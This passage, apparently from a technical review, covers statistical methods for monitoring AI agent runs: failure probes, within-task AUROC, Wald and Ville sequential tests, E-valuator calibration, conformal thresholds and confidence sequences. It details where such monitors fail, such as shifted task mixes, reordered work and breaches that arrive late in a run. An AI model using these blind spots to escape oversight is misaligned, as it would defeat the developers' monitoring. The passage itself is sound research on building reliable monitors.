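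They also ran the released version of *EarlyEval* on SWE-rebench. Before the agent had done anything, *EarlyEval* reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72, but its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.500, as expected when all attempts at a task still look identical. After one step, its 14 variants scored between 0.49 and 0.52 within task. Even at the end of the run they stayed below 0.58, while the pooled score reached 0.77. Knowing which tasks are hard helps with *EarlyEval*'s purpose of making benchmarks cheaper, but it would be a poor basis for stopping one attempt and keeping another.

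A model's internal activations might contain evidence that its visible behaviour does not. The researchers replayed the runs from Latent Programming Horizons through the original models, recorded the activations after one, three, five and ten turns, and trained a linear probe on them. Mean within-task AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The probing method could find information that was present, since it identified the repository almost perfectly from the activations and scored 1.000 when given a dummy feature containing the answer. A baseline using three measures of the prefix's length beat the best Laguna-XS.2 probe on pooled AUROC at every checkpoint, but scored 0.502 or 0.503 within task.

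The experiment was large enough to show that the Laguna-XS.2 probe's within-task AUROC is unlikely to be 0.554 or higher, but it could have missed an AUROC of 0.53. To save memory, the researchers also excluded Laguna-XS.2 runs longer than 16,000 tokens, so the result provides little evidence about long runs.

### Stronger models fail less predictably

The Llama models in the SWE-agent data are much weaker than Qwen3-Coder-480B, which may explain why their failures were easier to predict. Even among the Llama models, the ten-turn within-task AUROC fell from 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter model. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.66 between a model's capability and its within-task AUROC. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.

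The individual scores are noisy because LiveClawBench provides only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 59 per model. A score of 0.444 probably reflects chance rather than a monitor that is reliably wrong. The models also differ in more than capability. But the trend is still plausible, since a weak agent might show easy-to-spot signs of failure, such as repeated failing commands or malformed actions, while a strong agent's failure may look like competent work on a mistaken diagnosis, as in the matplotlib run. If so, monitors developed on small models will look better than they would on current models.

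### The same problem in written reasoning

Bulut studied reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Earlier researchers had trained probes on these traces to predict whether the answer would be correct, and reported AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, in some cases from the first four tokens. Bulut took 192,315 solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 91,573 problems and scored each one by how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. This score predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873, without using the text of the problem or the solution.

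Bulut then rebuilt one of the early probes using 128 maths problems, each with 256 solutions from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. After four tokens, the probe scored 0.849 across problems, close to the 0.84 in the original work. Among solutions to the same problem, it scored 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it stayed at chance at all ten checkpoints up to 512 tokens. Its score across problems fell to 0.586 by token 16 and about 0.55 by token 32. A monitor that measures a solution's progress should not get worse when given more of the solution. Bulut's explanation is that the early activations retain traces of the question, which fade as the model writes.

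Bulut then found some early signal by training a separate probe for each of the 22 problems that had enough successful and failed solutions. For three of these problems, the probe separated failures from successes after four tokens, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92. Those three accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had skipped the reasoning and answered directly. An unusual failure on a problem the model normally solves can therefore be detectable within a few tokens, but Bulut found no such signal for common failures on hard problems.

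The probe results come from one small model working on mathematics, and its traces contain no outside test results or error messages. Bulut also ran a smaller test on two other models, adding 15 early signals to a baseline that used only the question and the model. AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.853, but the interval for the gain, −0.054 to 0.167, includes both zero and a useful improvement.

A token limit can also make a model appear to have had a breakthrough. When researchers cut a trace at various points and let the model continue for a limited number of tokens, its success rate may rise suddenly only because the remaining work now fits the limit. Bulut compared each prefix with fresh attempts given the same total number of tokens. Only one of 178 problem-model pairs met the criteria for a breakthrough that a larger budget did not explain.

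### Evidence for early warning

The probes in *Doomed from the Start* reached an AUROC of 0.86 after one round, which seems to contradict all this, but they could have learned what hard tasks have in common, such as a crafting recipe with many steps. They were tested on tasks not used in training, which only rules out memorising which tasks fail. The AUROC pools all tasks, and although the agents attempted each task four or eight times, the paper does not compare failed and successful runs of the same task. Some of the signal may still come from the run going wrong, since these are small models of the kind whose failures are easier to read.

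Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, address a different weakness in monitors trained on final outcomes. Such training labels every prefix of a failed run as failing, even when the first few steps were sound. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash find the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and labelled only the prefixes from that step onwards as failing. Their monitor uses the agent's actions, the errors it meets, and how consistently it answers when asked several times for its next move. On two web-agent benchmarks, the monitor's AUROC across five models ranged from 0.654 to 0.838 (WebArena-Lite) and from 0.743 to 0.846 (Online-Mind2Web).

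These scores also pool tasks. The WebArena-Lite data contain 774 runs for 165 tasks and five models, or about one run per model and task, so a within-task comparison isn't possible. The labels may also help the monitor because the failing prefixes in a failed run always come after the sound ones, so a score that simply rises with the step number would get some credit.

A monitor called FailFast–RestartSmart tries to control for the task by training on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, it reduces token use by 14.6% to 20.4% at a false-positive rate of 5%. But it raises no alarm in the first 20 steps and also learns from progress on tests, so its success is evidence that failures become recognisable later in a run. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained their own monitor to rank runs of the same task, it scored only 0.526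 after one turn and 0.547 after five, far below the 0.84 to 0.93 at which stopping runs became worthwhile in their replays.

High early scores come from comparisons that mix tasks, and most of the signal disappears when researchers hold the task and model fixed. Nobody has yet run that check on the first-round probes or the web-agent monitors, so their scores aren't evidence that they can recognise a failing run early.

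### How much a prefix can reveal

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) worked out a limit on how well even a perfect monitor can perform when some failures are not yet visible. They trained monitors on the final outcomes of browser, customer-service, coding and command-line agents. They labelled a prefix (the steps so far) positive if the run fails and has at most H steps left.

The performance measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged prefixes that are positive, and recall is the share of positive prefixes that the monitor flags. A random monitor scores an AUPRC of r, the share of all prefixes that are positive, so the chance level varies between benchmarks.

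Some positive prefixes contain signs of trouble, such as repeated tool errors. Others look exactly like negative prefixes, and only later events reveal that the run was about to fail. If π is the share of positive prefixes with visible evidence, the best possible monitor ranks all of those first, but the rest remain scattered among the negatives. Its AUPRC can be at most

π + r(1 − π)² / (1 − πr) + [rπ(1 − π)(1 − r) / (1 − πr)²] × ln(1/(πr)).

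The first term comes from the visible failures, and the other two come from the positives that turn up by chance further down the ranking. If half of the positive prefixes show evidence and 10% of all prefixes are positive, the ceiling is 0.60. If 30% are positive, it is 0.73. More training data can't raise the ceiling, but a fuller record of the run might.

Nobody can observe π directly, and Huang and colleagues use the formula to interpret scores, not to estimate π. The limit also doesn't distinguish failing runs from hard tasks. If an agent nearly always fails a certain task, the task description alone sets that task's prefixes apart from most negative prefixes, so it counts as visible evidence. In the revised paper's data splits, every test task also appears in the training set, so a monitor could learn which tasks are hard.

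Good ranking didn't guarantee useful alarms either. Huang and colleagues set a target of false alarms on at most 10% of successful runs and checked how many failed runs each monitor caught:

| Benchmark | Best AUPRC | False-alarm rate | Failed runs caught | Failed runs caught early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (browser) | 0.900 | 7.9% | 28.7% | 0.7% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 0.710 | 8.9% | 97.9% | 19.2% |
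| SkillsBench (coding) | 0.533 | 10.5% | 95.4% | 3.9% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 0.557 | 10.1% | 96.5% | 17.8% |

WebArena has by far the highest AUPRC and the fewest useful alarms. Its AUPRC is high partly because its runs are short and mostly fail, so positive prefixes are common and even a random monitor scores fairly well. In the revised version's test data, with H set to three steps, 30% of WebArena prefixes are positive, compared with 7% to 9% on the other benchmarks.

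AUPRC also scores each prefix separately, whereas a single high score at any step can raise a false alarm on a successful run. To limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs, the threshold must be above every score in nine out of ten of them. A monitor can therefore rank most prefixes correctly and still need a threshold so high that few failing runs cross it before their last steps.

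## Can a monitor look after every step without raising too many false alarms?

Suppose a monitor checks a run after every step, and each check raises a false alarm on 5% of successful runs. Over 57 steps, the length of the matplotlib run, the share of successful runs with at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. It stays at 5% if the same runs set off the alarm at every check. If the checks are independent, it rises to about 95% (1 − 0.95^57 = 0.946).

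Checks on a growing body of evidence usually fall between these extremes, and medical statisticians worked out where. Imagine a trial of two equally good treatments in which the investigators run a standard 5% significance test every time a new batch of patients reports. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how often such investigators would end up announcing a difference. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gave cancer researchers these figures for a normally distributed measurement:

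| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The chance of a false positive grows more slowly than with independent checks because each test reuses all the earlier data. But it keeps growing, and with unlimited looks a false positive is certain. Yes-or-no outcomes give lower false-positive rates because no result from the first few patients can be extreme enough to count as a positive. A simulation in Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014) produced false positives in 17% of trials by the 50th look and 23% by the 100th.

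The simplest remedy is a stricter test at each look. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, Pocock would test each look at 1.06% if there were ten looks and 0.75% if there were twenty. McPherson had recommended almost the same level for ten looks in 1974. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts that he also wanted every trial to fix the number and timing of its looks in advance. This is awkward for an agent monitor because nobody knows beforehand how many steps a run will take. A developer could plan for the longest run allowed, but the test would then be needlessly strict for shorter runs.

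### Wald's two boundaries

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that needs no fixed number of looks. It compares two hypotheses by asking how much better one of them predicts the evidence. For a monitor, the comparison is

M_t = P(evidence up to step t | the run fails) / P(evidence up to step t | the run succeeds).

This likelihood ratio starts at 1. The test declares failure if M_t rises to an upper boundary A, declares success if it falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise waits for the next step. If α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and β the acceptable share of missed failures, Wald's boundaries are

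A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

With α at 5% and β at 20%, they are 16 and 0.21.

Any evidence that raises M_t to the upper boundary A or above is at least A times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one, so a failing run must be at least A times as likely to reach the boundary. If a failing run reaches it with probability 1 − β and a successful run with probability α, then 1 − β is at least Aα, so A can be at most (1 − β)/α. Wald set A equal to this limit. The resulting error rates are approximate because M_t usually goes a little past A instead of landing exactly on it.

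In an invented example, a monitor labels the run "suspicious" or "fine" after each step. Regardless of the earlier labels, each label has a 60% chance of being suspicious in a failing run and a 20% chance in a successful one. A suspicious label therefore multiplies M_t by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a fine label multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

| Step | Label | Multiply by | M_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine | 0.5 | 0.5 |
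| 2 | Suspicious | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Suspicious | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | Fine | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 5 | Suspicious | 3 | 6.75 |
| 6 | Suspicious | 3 | 20.25 |

The test continues through step 5 and ends at step 6 with a verdict of failure. If the first three labels had been "fine", M_t would have reached 0.125 and the test would have ended there with the opposite verdict.

Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's. Their theorem covers independent observations from the same distribution, which suits items from a production line better than an agent's steps. Wald's test served as a quality check in wartime production, according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*.

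The lower boundary is also less useful for an agent monitor. A run that looks sound at step 10 may go wrong at step 30, so a monitor that stopped checking once M_t fell to 0.21 would miss the later problem.

### Why it is safe to look at any time

With only an upper boundary, the argument above gives a simple guarantee. Since 1 − β cannot exceed 1, the false-alarm rate is at most 1/A, so a boundary of 20 keeps it at or below 5% however long the run lasts. The mathematician Jean Ville had proved a more general version in 1939:

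P(M_t ≥ 1/α at any step) ≤ α, if the run is a successful one.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains this kind of evidence as a bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis being tested, here that the run will succeed. If the hypothesis is true, the game is fair. In the invented example, the gambler's money triples with probability 0.2 and halves with probability 0.8, so on average it is multiplied by 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. No rule for when to stop can make a fair game profitable on average. If the gambler plans to stop on reaching 20 units, the average amount at the end is still at most 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most one in 20.

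M_t is an e-process, a nonnegative running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping point if the hypothesis is true. A monitor can check it after every step because, by Ville's inequality, the probability that M_t ever reaches 1/α is at most α under that hypothesis. Checking less often or stopping at a convenient moment therefore cannot raise the false-alarm rate above α.

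This freedom makes real effects harder to detect. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* simulates a trial of a reading app with a look after every ten pupils per group, up to 1,000. If the app does nothing, an ordinary 5% test finds an effect in 37.6% of trials, compared with about 2% for an e-process. If the app raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the e-process detects the effect in 21% of trials by 200 pupils per group, while a single test planned for that size would detect it in 52%. By 1,000 pupils per group, the e-process detects it in 92% of trials.

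The steps don't have to be independent or alike. Ville's inequality requires only that, in successful runs, the next multiplier averages at most 1 given everything seen so far. If suspicious labels are equally common in failing and successful runs during the reading phase, each one multiplies M_t by 1 and leaves it unchanged. The same label might multiply M_t by 10 after the agent has edited and tested its code. So a predictable order of work doesn't have to make the test unreliable, as long as we know how common each label is at each stage in both kinds of run.

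### How E-valuator learns the ratio

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real agent, so in E-valuator Sadhuka and colleagues estimate them from finished runs. They call the model that scores each step a verifier, and any verifier will do:

1. Collect finished runs with their scores and outcomes, and split them at random into two halves.
2. On one half, train a separate classifier for each step. It takes all the scores up to step t and estimates the chance of success, g_t.
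3. Convert that estimate into a likelihood ratio: M_t = (1 − g_t)/g_t × π/(1 − π), where π is the agent's overall success rate.
4. In the other half, take only the successful runs, note the highest M_t that each one reached, and set the alarm threshold near the top of these maxima.
5. In live use, raise an alarm the first time M_t exceeds the threshold.

For example, if the agent succeeds in 60% of its runs and the classifier estimates a 20% chance that this run will succeed, then M_t is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6.

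The conversion in step 3 is necessary because a threshold on the chance of success doesn't control false alarms, even if the estimates are accurate. Sadhuka and colleagues imagine a verifier that correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. Stopping every run with a chance below 1% would stop the whole larger group, which contains about half of all the successful runs.

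A run's chance of failing also depends on how often the agent normally fails, so a ratio of 20 doesn't mean that the run has a 95% chance of failing. If the agent normally succeeds in 90% of its runs, a run with a ratio of 20 still has a 31% chance of success.

Step 4 accounts for checking the run repeatedly. A run raises an alarm exactly when its highest M_t exceeds the threshold, so each run contributes only that number to the calibration, however many steps it has. This works for any score, even a badly estimated ratio, and doesn't assume anything about how the scores at different steps are related. Ville's threshold of 1/α is safe only if the ratio is exact.

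With confidence 1 − δ, the threshold set from the calibration data will trigger alarms on at most a share α of future successful runs. The δ accounts for the risk that the calibration sample is unrepresentative. The guarantee applies to each run's final outcome rather than to an average over its steps.

The guarantee also sets a minimum amount of data. Even the highest maximum in the sample might lie below the level that 95% of successful runs stay under. With n successful runs, the chance of this is 0.95^n, so

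n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With α and δ both at 0.05, n must be at least 59 successful runs. At 58, the risk is still 5.1%, above the limit set by δ, so E-valuator never raises an alarm. At 59, the threshold is the highest maximum in the sample, and using the second-highest requires at least 93 successes. Only successful runs in the second half of the data count, so a developer whose agent succeeds half the time needs about 236 finished runs. In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues assigned nine-tenths of the total error to α and one-tenth to δ. For a total of 5%, that raises the minimum from 59 successes to 116.

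### What the experiments found

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Two tool-using agents and Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning step by step, produced the runs. The verifiers were mediocre, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.70. The researchers calibrated on 20% of the runs, tested on the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits. E-valuator kept within its false-alarm limit on all six datasets. On HotpotQA, where an agent looks up facts to answer questions, a limit of 40% gave these results:

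| Method | False-alarm rate | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, stopping below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Learned ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, with a threshold set from each run's worst score | 12% | 36% |

Both methods that calibrate on whole runs kept false alarms within the 40% limit, but the learned ratio caught more than twice as many failures as the raw score. That limit is very loose, though, and few developers would accept a monitor that stops almost a third of successful runs.

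On one dataset, E-valuator kept 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens, but on MATH it kept 86% with 84% of the tokens, which is hardly better than skipping 16% of the problems at random. Many of the MATH alarms came after the first step and may have been caused by hard problems as much as by bad starts.

Using a separate classifier for each step matters most when evidence arrives in a fixed order. If a verifier gives every run low scores while the agent is still reading, the classifier for step 5 learns that low scores are normal there. A drop in score at step 30 can still raise the ratio if successful runs never show one at that step. But the classifier for a late step is trained only on runs that lasted that long. Once the remaining training runs no longer include both successes and failures, E-valuator reuses its last classifier.

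A few hundred calibration runs were enough in these experiments, though the results were noisier with only 100. But the runs were short. E-valuator raised alarms on failing runs after about three steps on HotpotQA and five or six on MATH. A coding agent may take 57 steps, and a classifier with 57 scores as input would probably need far more data.

### Dividing a budget of false stops

*Doomed from the Start* divides the permitted false stops among the first six rounds of a run. Its activation probes score the run after each of these rounds, and the run continues only if it passes that round's own threshold. The researchers set a target for recall, which here means the share of successful runs that pass all six thresholds.

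The recall of each gate doesn't determine the total. If two gates each pass 98% of successful runs and block the same ones, together they pass 98%. If they block different ones, they pass 96%. With six such gates, the total could be anywhere from 88% to 98%, so the researchers measure it on complete runs:

1. Give each gate a recall budget of 85%, 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% or 100%. A budget of 100% switches the gate off.
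2. Set each gate's threshold on calibration runs so that, with 95% confidence, it passes at least its budgeted share of the successful runs that reach it.
3. Simulate all six gates together on a separate set of runs, and measure the total recall and the tokens saved.
4. Do this for all 46,656 combinations of budgets, discard those whose recall is less than two percentage points above the target, and keep the one that saves the most.

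The search can switch off a gate at a round where the probe is unreliable and spend the budget elsewhere. This made a large difference in WebShop, where two of the three probes improved sharply after the first round or two:

| Environment and model | Best single gate, 90% recall | Six gates, 90% recall | Six gates, 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
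| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

Giving every gate the same budget saved at most 8.3% of generated tokens, and none in WebShop.

The savings also depend on access to the model's activations. Replacing the probe with simple behavioural features, such as error counts and token probabilities, cut the saving for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop at 95% recall from 41.6% to 9.9%. The probes may also partly be recognising hard tasks, so these savings don't show how well the gates would choose between several attempts at the same task.

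Average recall came within 2.4 percentage points of its target in every setting, but individual results varied more. When the procedure was repeated on 20 random splits of the data for Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, four of the 20 results fell below the promised recall at some targets. Without the two-point margin, up to 12 did. Searching through thousands of combinations tends to pick one that happened to do well on the data used for the search.

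A developer who wants a firm guarantee can freeze the gates and then test them on fresh runs. By the same formula as for E-valuator, certifying 95% recall at 95% confidence takes at least 59 successful runs, 98% recall takes 149 and 99% takes 299. A better probe cannot reduce these minimums, and they suffice only if the gates stop none of the successful runs in the sample. For 95% recall, one false stop raises the requirement to 93 and two raise it to 124, so gates with a false-stop rate close to the allowed limit will need a much larger sample.

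The method saves few tokens when successes are scarce. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 106 of 477 runs. At the 95% target, the gates saved 2.4% of tokens and kept 97.4% of the successes.

### One threshold for every step

A much simpler monitor may do almost as well. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests one that raises an alarm the first time the verifier's latest score falls below a single fixed threshold. The tests covered mathematical solutions and conversations in which the model might say something harmful.

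One version of their monitor uses a technique called conformal risk control. It picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(false alarms among n successful calibration runs + 1) / (n + 1)

is no higher than the permitted rate. With 99 successful runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may cause up to four false alarms. This takes only 19 successes to get started, compared with 59 for E-valuator, but the promise is weaker. It limits the false-alarm rate on average over all the calibration samples a developer might have drawn, and the threshold from any one sample may exceed the limit. A stricter version offers the same kind of high-confidence guarantee as E-valuator.

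*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, gives approximate results for the simpler version at a false-alarm limit of 20%:

| Data | Caught by single threshold | Caught by E-valuator | Average alarm point, single threshold | Average alarm point, E-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm (harmful text) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
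| Red Teaming (attacks on a chatbot) | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The alarm point is how much of the output the model had produced when the alarm went off. Its average covers only the failures each monitor caught. On the Red Teaming data, the single threshold may look faster partly because it missed conversations that turned harmful late.

These results seem to conflict with those of Sadhuka and colleagues, who found that a calibrated threshold on the raw score caught far fewer failures than E-valuator. Verifier quality probably explains much of the difference. Schirmer and colleagues used a model trained to judge each step of a mathematical solution for MATH, and one trained to spot harmful text as it appears for FineHarm. For HotpotQA, Sadhuka and colleagues simply asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for a probability. E-valuator also did much better on the Red Teaming conversations, where the verifier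 was again not trained for the task. The history of the scores seems to add little unless the verifier is weak.

Schirmer and colleagues also ran a version of E-valuator that uses Ville's threshold of 1/α. On Mistral's solutions, its false-alarm rate exceeded the limit when the limit was set at 5% or 10%. Mistral solved only 26% of the problems, so there were few successes to learn the ratio from.

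A fixed threshold can miss failing runs when evidence arrives in a predictable order. Suppose that scores in successful runs often fall to 0.3 while the agent reads but stay above 0.8 once it starts testing. To avoid false alarms, the threshold must be below 0.3. A failing run whose score drops to 0.5 during testing then sets off no alarm, although no successful run scores that low at that stage. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor ignores how scores depend on the step, and suggest separate thresholds for different steps as future work. The problem may be minor for solutions of a few steps but serious for a coding agent that spends its first twenty steps reading.

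### New runs must resemble the old ones

All these thresholds are calibrated on the assumption that new runs will have the same agent, mix of tasks and verifier as the calibration runs. If any of these changes, the false-alarm rate can exceed its limit without warning. *Doomed from the Start* advises refitting the probes and thresholds on new labelled runs after such a change, and does not test whether the gates still work in a new environment.

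The calibration runs must also be independent. Eight successful attempts at one task tend to get similar scores, so 59 successes from ten tasks provide less information than 59 successes from 59 different tasks. The formula for the minimum sample does not account for this.

Even a valid limit on the false-alarm rate holds only on average over the mix of tasks. Suppose 90% of an agent's successes come from easy tasks and never set off an alarm, while the other 10% come from hard tasks and set one off half the time. The overall false-alarm rate is 5%, which meets a 5% limit, but the monitor stops half the runs that would have succeeded on hard tasks, and the developer may value those most.

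Changing the order in which an agent works can have the same effect as changing its tasks. If a developer tells a coding agent to write a test before it reads the code, a normal fifth step will look different from any fifth step in the calibration data. False alarms could then become much more common, even if the agent succeeds as often as before, until the developer collects enough new runs to recalibrate the monitor.

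## Why can a valid sequential test still be wrong about the whole run?

An anytime-valid test lets an observer check the evidence after every step without raising the error rate. But the evidence comes only from the steps taken so far, and the rest of the run may be different.

Suppose an agent will take 1,000 steps and sometimes commits a minor breach, such as writing a file outside its project folder. The chance of a breach is 1% at each of the first 600 steps, while the agent mostly reads, and 10% at each of the last 400, when it edits and runs code. On average, this gives 6 breaches in the first part and 40 in the second, for a total of 46, or 4.6% of all steps.

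An observer looks after step 600, has seen exactly six breaches, and asks whether the agent's breach rate could be 4.6%. A simple e-process for this question takes the probability of the evidence averaged over every possible rate from 0 to 100%, all weighted equally, and divides it by the probability of the evidence at a rate of 4.6%:

E = ∫ q⁶(1 − q)⁵⁹⁴ dq / (0.046⁶ × 0.954⁵⁹⁴) ≈ 3,900.

The usual threshold for the ratio is 20, so the evidence against 4.6% looks overwhelming. If four of the breaches came in the first 400 steps, the ratio had reached 67 by then.

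The test correctly rejected the hypothesis that every step carries a 4.6% chance of a breach, since the chance has been 1% at every step so far. The observer goes wrong only by treating this as a finding about the whole run, over which the chance per step will average 4.6%.

### The average so far

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each step, that all contain their targets at once with a stated probability such as 95%. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, constructed such intervals for processes that change over time. If X_i is 1 when step i contains a breach and 0 otherwise, their target at step t is

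μ_t = (1/t) × Σ E[X_i | everything before step i], summed over steps 1 to t.

This is the average chance of a breach over the steps taken so far, and it moves whenever the rate changes:

| Steps taken | Expected breaches | Average so far (μ_t) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6 | 1.0% |
| 700 | 16 | 2.3% |
| 800 | 26 | 3.3% |
| 900 | 36 | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 46 | 4.6% |

The e-process above also gives an interval of all rates for which the ratio stays below 20. After step 600, the interval runs from 0.12% to 3.5%. It contains its target at that step, 1.0%, but not the run's final average.

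*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) develops an approximate version for large samples, which also estimates the running average "so far". Neither method's guarantee covers steps that have not happened yet.

A wide interval can hide the problem. Howard and colleagues give a formula that works for any measurement between 0 and 1, and on this example its interval reaches about 5.2%. That includes the final average of 4.6%, but only because the formula gives wide intervals for small samples. After a longer quiet phase, its interval would exclude the final average too.

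### Reading a finished run in random order

Once the run is over, an evaluator can read its steps in random order and estimate the breach rate without checking all 1,000. The steps read so far are a fair sample of the whole run, even though the breaches cluster at the end.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, worked out intervals for this situation. They treat the items as fixed, so only the order in which someone looks at them is random. In their example, an urn holds 650 green balls and 350 red ones. After 61 draws, the intervals for the two colours no longer overlapped, so an observer could conclude with 95% confidence that most of the balls were green.

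For the agent's run, the method works as follows:

1. Give each possible total, from 0 to 1,000 breaches, the same starting probability of 1/1,001.
2. After each step read, update these probabilities by Bayes' theorem, assuming that every unread step is equally likely to come next.
3. Keep every total whose starting probability is less than 20 times its updated one. These totals form the 95% interval.

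A random sample of 600 steps would contain about 28 of the 46 breaches. Applying the same calculation to the first 600 steps in their original order gives a very different answer:

| Steps read | Breaches found | 95% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|
| First 600 in order | 6 | 6 to 26 |
| 600 chosen at random | 28 | 31 to 72 |

The true total is 46. The interval from the ordered steps is narrower and misses 46, because step 2 of the method assumes the steps were shuffled, and they weren't.

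With random order, the evaluator can stop reading whenever the interval is narrow enough. Because the total is now fixed, the evaluator can also keep only the values that appear in every interval so far. This would be a mistake with intervals for an average that changes during the run. In the example, the upper limit of 3.5% from step 600 would still apply at the end of the run, when the average is 4.6%.

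Election auditors face the same difficulty. The first ballots counted may all come from one district, so a large early lead can disappear however carefully officials count. Auditors therefore draw ballots at random from all those cast. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) mentions vote audits as a use of these methods, because tighter intervals let auditors reach a decision sooner.

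A step in an agent's run is harder to interpret on its own than a ballot. Whether deleting a file was a breach may depend on an instruction 200 steps earlier. The reviewer can look up that earlier context, but should count only breaches in the steps drawn at random. Otherwise, steps just before a sampled one get an extra chance of being counted.

### Sampling from every phase

If the evaluator already knows where the phases (statisticians call them strata) begin and end, it makes sense to sample from each one. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) distinguishes the mixture one wants to know about from the mixture one happens to sample. In the example, the early phase makes up 60% of the run and the late phase 40%.

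Suppose the evaluator picks a phase by tossing a fair coin, then reads a random step from it. Early steps now make up only half the sample, so each early breach should count as 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 breaches and each late one as 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The weighted average comes out right:

0.5 × 1% × 1.2 + 0.5 × 10% × 0.8 = 4.6%.

Neyman's 1934 rule would be more efficient than the equal split. It divides a fixed amount of reading among the phases in proportion to each phase's share of the run times the standard deviation of its results. Here it would put two-thirds of the reading into the last 400 steps, where breaches are more common and the results therefore vary more.

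An evaluator who needs only the average for the run can put the weighted results into a single confidence sequence. In a simplified case with J equally important phases, or strata, Hait finds that keeping a separate interval for each one makes the combined interval at least √J times as wide. With two phases, that is at least 41% wider, and detecting a given difference takes about twice as many observations. Hait reports that Spertus, Sridhar and Stark showed in 2024 that tests can combine evidence across strata more efficiently when nobody needs the separate intervals.

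Separate intervals are useful if the mix of phases might change. If the next run has a late phase of 900 steps instead of 400, and the rates stay the same, its average will be 6.4%. An evaluator can calculate this from the estimates for each phase, but not from the overall figure of 4.6% alone.

Both designs require every phase with nonzero weight to have some chance of being sampled. At step 600 of a live run, the late phase has no chance of being sampled, so the weight on a late breach would be 0.4 divided by zero. No adjustment to the early steps can make up for that. Reading the first 600 steps in random order doesn't help either, because it gives a fair sample of the early phase only.

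Evidence about the late phase has to come from somewhere other than the early steps, most obviously from finished runs by the same agent. Using those runs means assuming that the current one will resemble them, so the estimate depends on a model of the later steps as well as on the steps observed so far.

### Treatments that start working late

Cancer researchers have met this problem in trials of immune therapies, which stimulate the patient's immune system and can take months to have an effect. In a trial of the melanoma drug ipilimumab, the survival curves of the treated and untreated groups did not separate for about four months.

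Large clinical trials often include a futility rule, which stops a trial early if the treatment looks unlikely to succeed. This spares patients a useless drug. But if a drug's benefit comes late, its early results will look like those of a useless drug, and the rule may make a false stop, ending the trial of an effective treatment.

Chen (2013), in *Statistical issues and challenges in immuno-oncology*, simulated a trial with 680 patients and 512 deaths. The drug cut the death rate at any given moment by a quarter, which statisticians write as a hazard ratio of 0.75. With an immediate benefit, the trial had a 90% chance of detecting it. Chen then delayed the benefit by three months:

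| | Immediate benefit | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting the benefit | 90% | 70% |
| Chance of stopping early for success | 25% | 6% |
| Chance of stopping early for futility | 1% | 8% |

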